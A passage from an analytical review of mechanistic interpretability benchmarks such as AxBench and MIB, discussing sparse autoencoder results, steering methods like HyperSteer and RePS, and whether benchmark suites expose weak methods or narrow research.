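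This result is credible partly because the team had good reason to want SAEs to work. Google had paid to train GemmaScope, the SAEs that AxBench tested. The result also makes the suites' effect harder to measure. A decision by a leading laboratory would change which papers people write and which comparisons reviewers ask for, and anyone relying on a simple before-and-after count would attribute that change to AxBench.

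The negative results weren't fully independent, since two of Kantamneni's four co-authors had also worked on GemmaScope. But none of them required a benchmark, only a suitable baseline and a team willing to report that the baseline did better. The disagreement over SAE classifiers shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. One 2025 study got good results for SAEs against a baseline that read only the last token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes that combine information across tokens had a smaller advantage when ordinary probes could do the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies examined ways of combining tokens.

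Low participation in the suites is also evidence against a large effect. MIB's shared task drew only four teams. In June 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) was still calling for authors to use public benchmarks for circuits and causal variables, include negative controls, and disclose any way that test data could have influenced their method, which suggests that these practices were not yet standard. The suites also didn't stop people from working on SAEs. The register lists 53 studies for 2025 and 66 for 2026, although some of these began before the criticism because of publication delays.

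The suites probably made prompting a standard comparison in one part of the steering literature and gave SAE critics a shared set of measures. There is little sign yet that they changed the tests used in most circuit papers or were the main reason for doubts about SAEs.

### Whether suites expose weak methods or narrow the research

Wu and colleagues end the AxBench paper by arguing that benchmarks like theirs are necessary for progress, whatever the results. The improved steering vector supports this claim. The 0.026 result showed that something was wrong with a method or its set-up, and the same group fixed much of the problem within four months.

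The opposing worry is that researchers will work on whatever a suite can score. Mueller and colleagues added less-studied tasks to MIB with this in mind. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a related objection to AxBench. It credits the suite with making methods easier to compare, but objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often very specific and aren't organised by subject or level of detail, and that the test instructions are sampled at random rather than chosen to test a particular concept. The paper proposes a benchmark arranged as a hierarchy, from broad behaviours to detailed ones. These objections concern what AxBench leaves out, and they don't show that anyone dropped a research topic because of it.

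HyperSteer gives the worry some support. It trains on all of AxBench's roughly 16,000 concepts, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that GemmaScope's feature labels limit the quality of those concepts. A method can therefore become very good at the kind of request that appears in a list of SAE features, and its developers would need other tests to find out whether it handles anything else.

The RePS paper is a counterexample, because it also tested something the original AxBench score does not measure. It tested whether steering could stop a model from following a rule, such as including a telephone number in each answer, when the user tries to override the ban. On the 27B model, a RePS vector scored 0.734, while a prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. When the user did not try to override the ban, prompting was better at suppressing concepts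 (1.258 against 1.031). The original AxBench score measures only how well a method adds a concept, so it would not have shown the one situation in which steering clearly beat prompting.

The count of baselines could also test this worry if coders recorded which models and concepts each paper used. A rise in papers on Gemma 2 would be weak evidence, because Google released GemmaScope about six months before AxBench appeared, and that would have attracted people to those models anyway. It would be more useful to know how many methods that beat prompting on AxBench also beat it on a task from outside AxBench.
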